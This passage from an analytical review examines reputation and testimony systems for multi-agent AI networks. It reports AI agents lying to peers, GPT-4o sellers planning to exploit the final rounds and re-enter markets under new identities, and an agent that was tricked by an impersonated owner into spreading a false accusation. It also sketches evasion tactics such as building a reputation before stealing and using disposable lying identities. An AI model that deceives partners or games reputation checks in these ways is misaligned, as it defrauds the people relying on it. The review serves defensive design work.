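A large gap counts against the witness. The agent accepts testimony if the gap is small or if it already trusts the witness. It then adds the witness's counts to its own at a reduced weight, so that testimony cannot easily outweigh its direct experience.

The test is weakest for peers the agent has never dealt with, which are the ones it most needs testimony about. Suppose the agent tolerates a gap of up to 2 and gives testimony a tenth of its normal weight. A witness reports that a peer did nine bad pieces of work and one good one. If the agent's own counts for that peer are two bad and eight good, the gap is 4.6 and it rejects the report. If it has never dealt with the peer, its own estimate is so uncertain that the gap is only 1.3, and it accepts the report. Two such witnesses would raise the peer's rating for bad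 work from 0.5 to 0.7, enough for the agent to shut it out.

The test also can't distinguish a lie from a true report that conflicts with the agent's own experience. If a peer treats this agent well but cheats everyone else, a truthful warning produces the same gap of 4.6, and the witness loses some credibility.

Li and colleagues measured how well groups answered 153 multiple-choice questions when some members had instructions to mislead the others.

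| Group | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 truthful | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 truthful, 1 liar | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 truthful, 2 liars | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 truthful, 3 liars | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 truthful, 5 liars | 53.6% | 86.3% |

Reputation scores made a very large difference when liars were common. With three liars among five agents, they brought the group back to 83.0%, the same as a single model using step-by-step reasoning.

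These results support checking agents' work and excluding those that fail, but they provide little evidence about testimony. The liars gave misleading answers but didn't make false reports about their peers. Li and colleagues also didn't compare direct experience alone with direct experience plus testimony, and their published pseudocode updates reputations only from direct checks.

### A sender that waits for higher stakes

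The saboteur in TASMAN and the liars in Li and colleagues' groups misbehaved from the start. A more patient sender would act like the enemy in Sobel's model, which tells the truth until a lie becomes valuable enough. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows how a good reputation can create the opportunity for such a lie, because clients entrust more money to an agent with a better record.

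In their main example, an agent earns a fee of 6% on the money it handles and could steal 70% of it. Suppose it handles $100 per period and values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's. Staying honest is worth $6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $60, and stealing is worth $70. If starting again under a new identity costs $50, theft isn't worthwhile. Once the agent's reputation brings in $1,000 per period, honesty is worth $600 and theft $700, so theft pays even after the $50. (This leaves out what the agent would earn under its new identity, and assumes that reputations change very slowly.)

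If the agent were more patient and valued the next period's income at 95% of today's, honesty would be worth $120 for every $70 it could steal, and a larger reputation would make it more trustworthy. A deposit can have the same effect. If the less patient agent loses a deposit worth 20% of the money it handles when it steals, it gains only $50 from theft for every $60 from honesty. But tying up the deposit has a cost, which makes honest work less profitable.

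Gatta and colleagues analysed this model mathematically and numerically but did not test it on real agents. The closest evidence comes from Lei and colleagues, who asked their GPT-4o sellers about their plans in a market with ratings but no deposits. Every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and 23% of answers showed an intention to exploit imbalances in value. But the number of low-quality products settled at 10 to 13 per round after the first round and did not surge at the end.

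Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose that an agent should need more trust to take riskier actions. Their system would divide trust in the agent's information and plan by the risk, then act, ask a person or refuse, depending on the result. They argue for this design but report no experiment. It would limit what a moderately trusted sender could do, but a patient sender could still build up trust on small jobs, as the sellers of the fake painting on eBay did.

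### Witnesses that spread false reports

At least one study has tested false testimony directly. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to cooperate with each other based partly on gossip. Two attackers always refused to cooperate, praised each other, and falsely accused the other agents. With most of the language models tested, the ordinary agents still did better than the attackers because they compared reports and discounted the accusations.

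The attackers' own conduct helped expose them, though, because an agent that saw them repeatedly refuse to cooperate had reason to doubt their praise of each other. A witness that worked honestly and lied only about its competitors would be harder to catch, but the experiment didn't include one.

An honest witness can also pass on someone else's lie. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posed as an agent's owner, told it about a fabricated emergency and asked it to warn others about a named person. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list and beyond. Agents that received the accusation from several contacts might mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Scoring each witness wouldn't prevent this unless the system also tracked where each claim began.

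*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes treating feedback as a repeated game to discourage dishonest reports. Any such scheme needs a way to identify dishonest reports. If it relies on agreement with the majority, it will punish an agent that truthfully reports misconduct no other agent witnessed.

### Starting again under a new name

Reputation deters cheating only if the cheat has to keep its record. Mittal estimates that an overclaimer's expected loss of future earnings is about

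δ ÷ (1 − δ) × p × g

where p is the chance of being caught in each period and δ is how much the agent values the next period's income relative to this one's. With δ at 0.9, the loss exceeds g if p is above one in nine. If the agent can discard its identity for free, the loss disappears, and Mittal acknowledges that his remedy may then fail.

In Li and colleagues' design, an excluded agent can escape its record by rejoining under another name. Two failed checks raise a new agent's rating from 0.5 to 0.77, which excludes it, but under a new name its rating is 0.5 again and it can receive work immediately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system is vulnerable until it has gathered evidence about a newcomer, but they didn't test returning agents. In Lei and colleagues' market, 63% of sellers' answers showed an intention to re-enter under a new identity, and some sellers did.

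A network can discourage agents from taking new identities by giving newcomers only small jobs, but this also holds back honest newcomers. A deposit avoids part of this problem because an agent pays it before it has a record and loses the money if it cheats, even if it then changes identity.

### Should a score be able to turn negative?

Most of these systems can reduce a sender's influence to zero but can't treat its reports as evidence for the opposite, which can waste information. Suppose three honest agents are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and a fourth is right only 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a listener that ignores the fourth agent and follows the majority of the others is right 78% of the time. A listener that also uses the opposite of the fourth agent's report, weighted by Bayes' rule, is right 85% of the time.

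If the fourth agent notices and starts telling the truth 80% of the time, the same weights reduce the listener's accuracy to 47%, worse than a coin toss. Inverting the reports is better than ignoring them only if the chance that the sender has already switched is below one in six. A sender with opposed interests has good reason to switch, as in the four-stage chase.

Inversion would have helped less in the experiments above. In a question with four options, learning that a liar's answer is wrong raises the chance of guessing correctly only from 25% to 33%. In TASMAN, the saboteur rejected deals so regularly that its rejections revealed almost nothing about whether a deal was good. Its score under the beta formula stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, so a rule that inverted reports whenever the score fell below 0.5 would have switched on and off with small changes in the score.

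Negative weights would be especially easy to exploit in testimony. An attacker could create a disposable identity, let it earn a reputation for lying, and then have it denounce the attacker's main identity. A system that inverted the denunciation would treat it as praise. Ignoring discredited witnesses prevents this attack.

Inversion is safer when the cause is a stable fault, like the crossed wire that swaps 0s and 1s. Even then, the listener needs to check the signal occasionally against known outcomes, because a repair would make the inverted signal wrong. If the sender may be hostile, a system could record its estimate that the sender is right less often than chance and use that estimate to trigger a check, while giving the sender's next report no weight in the decision.
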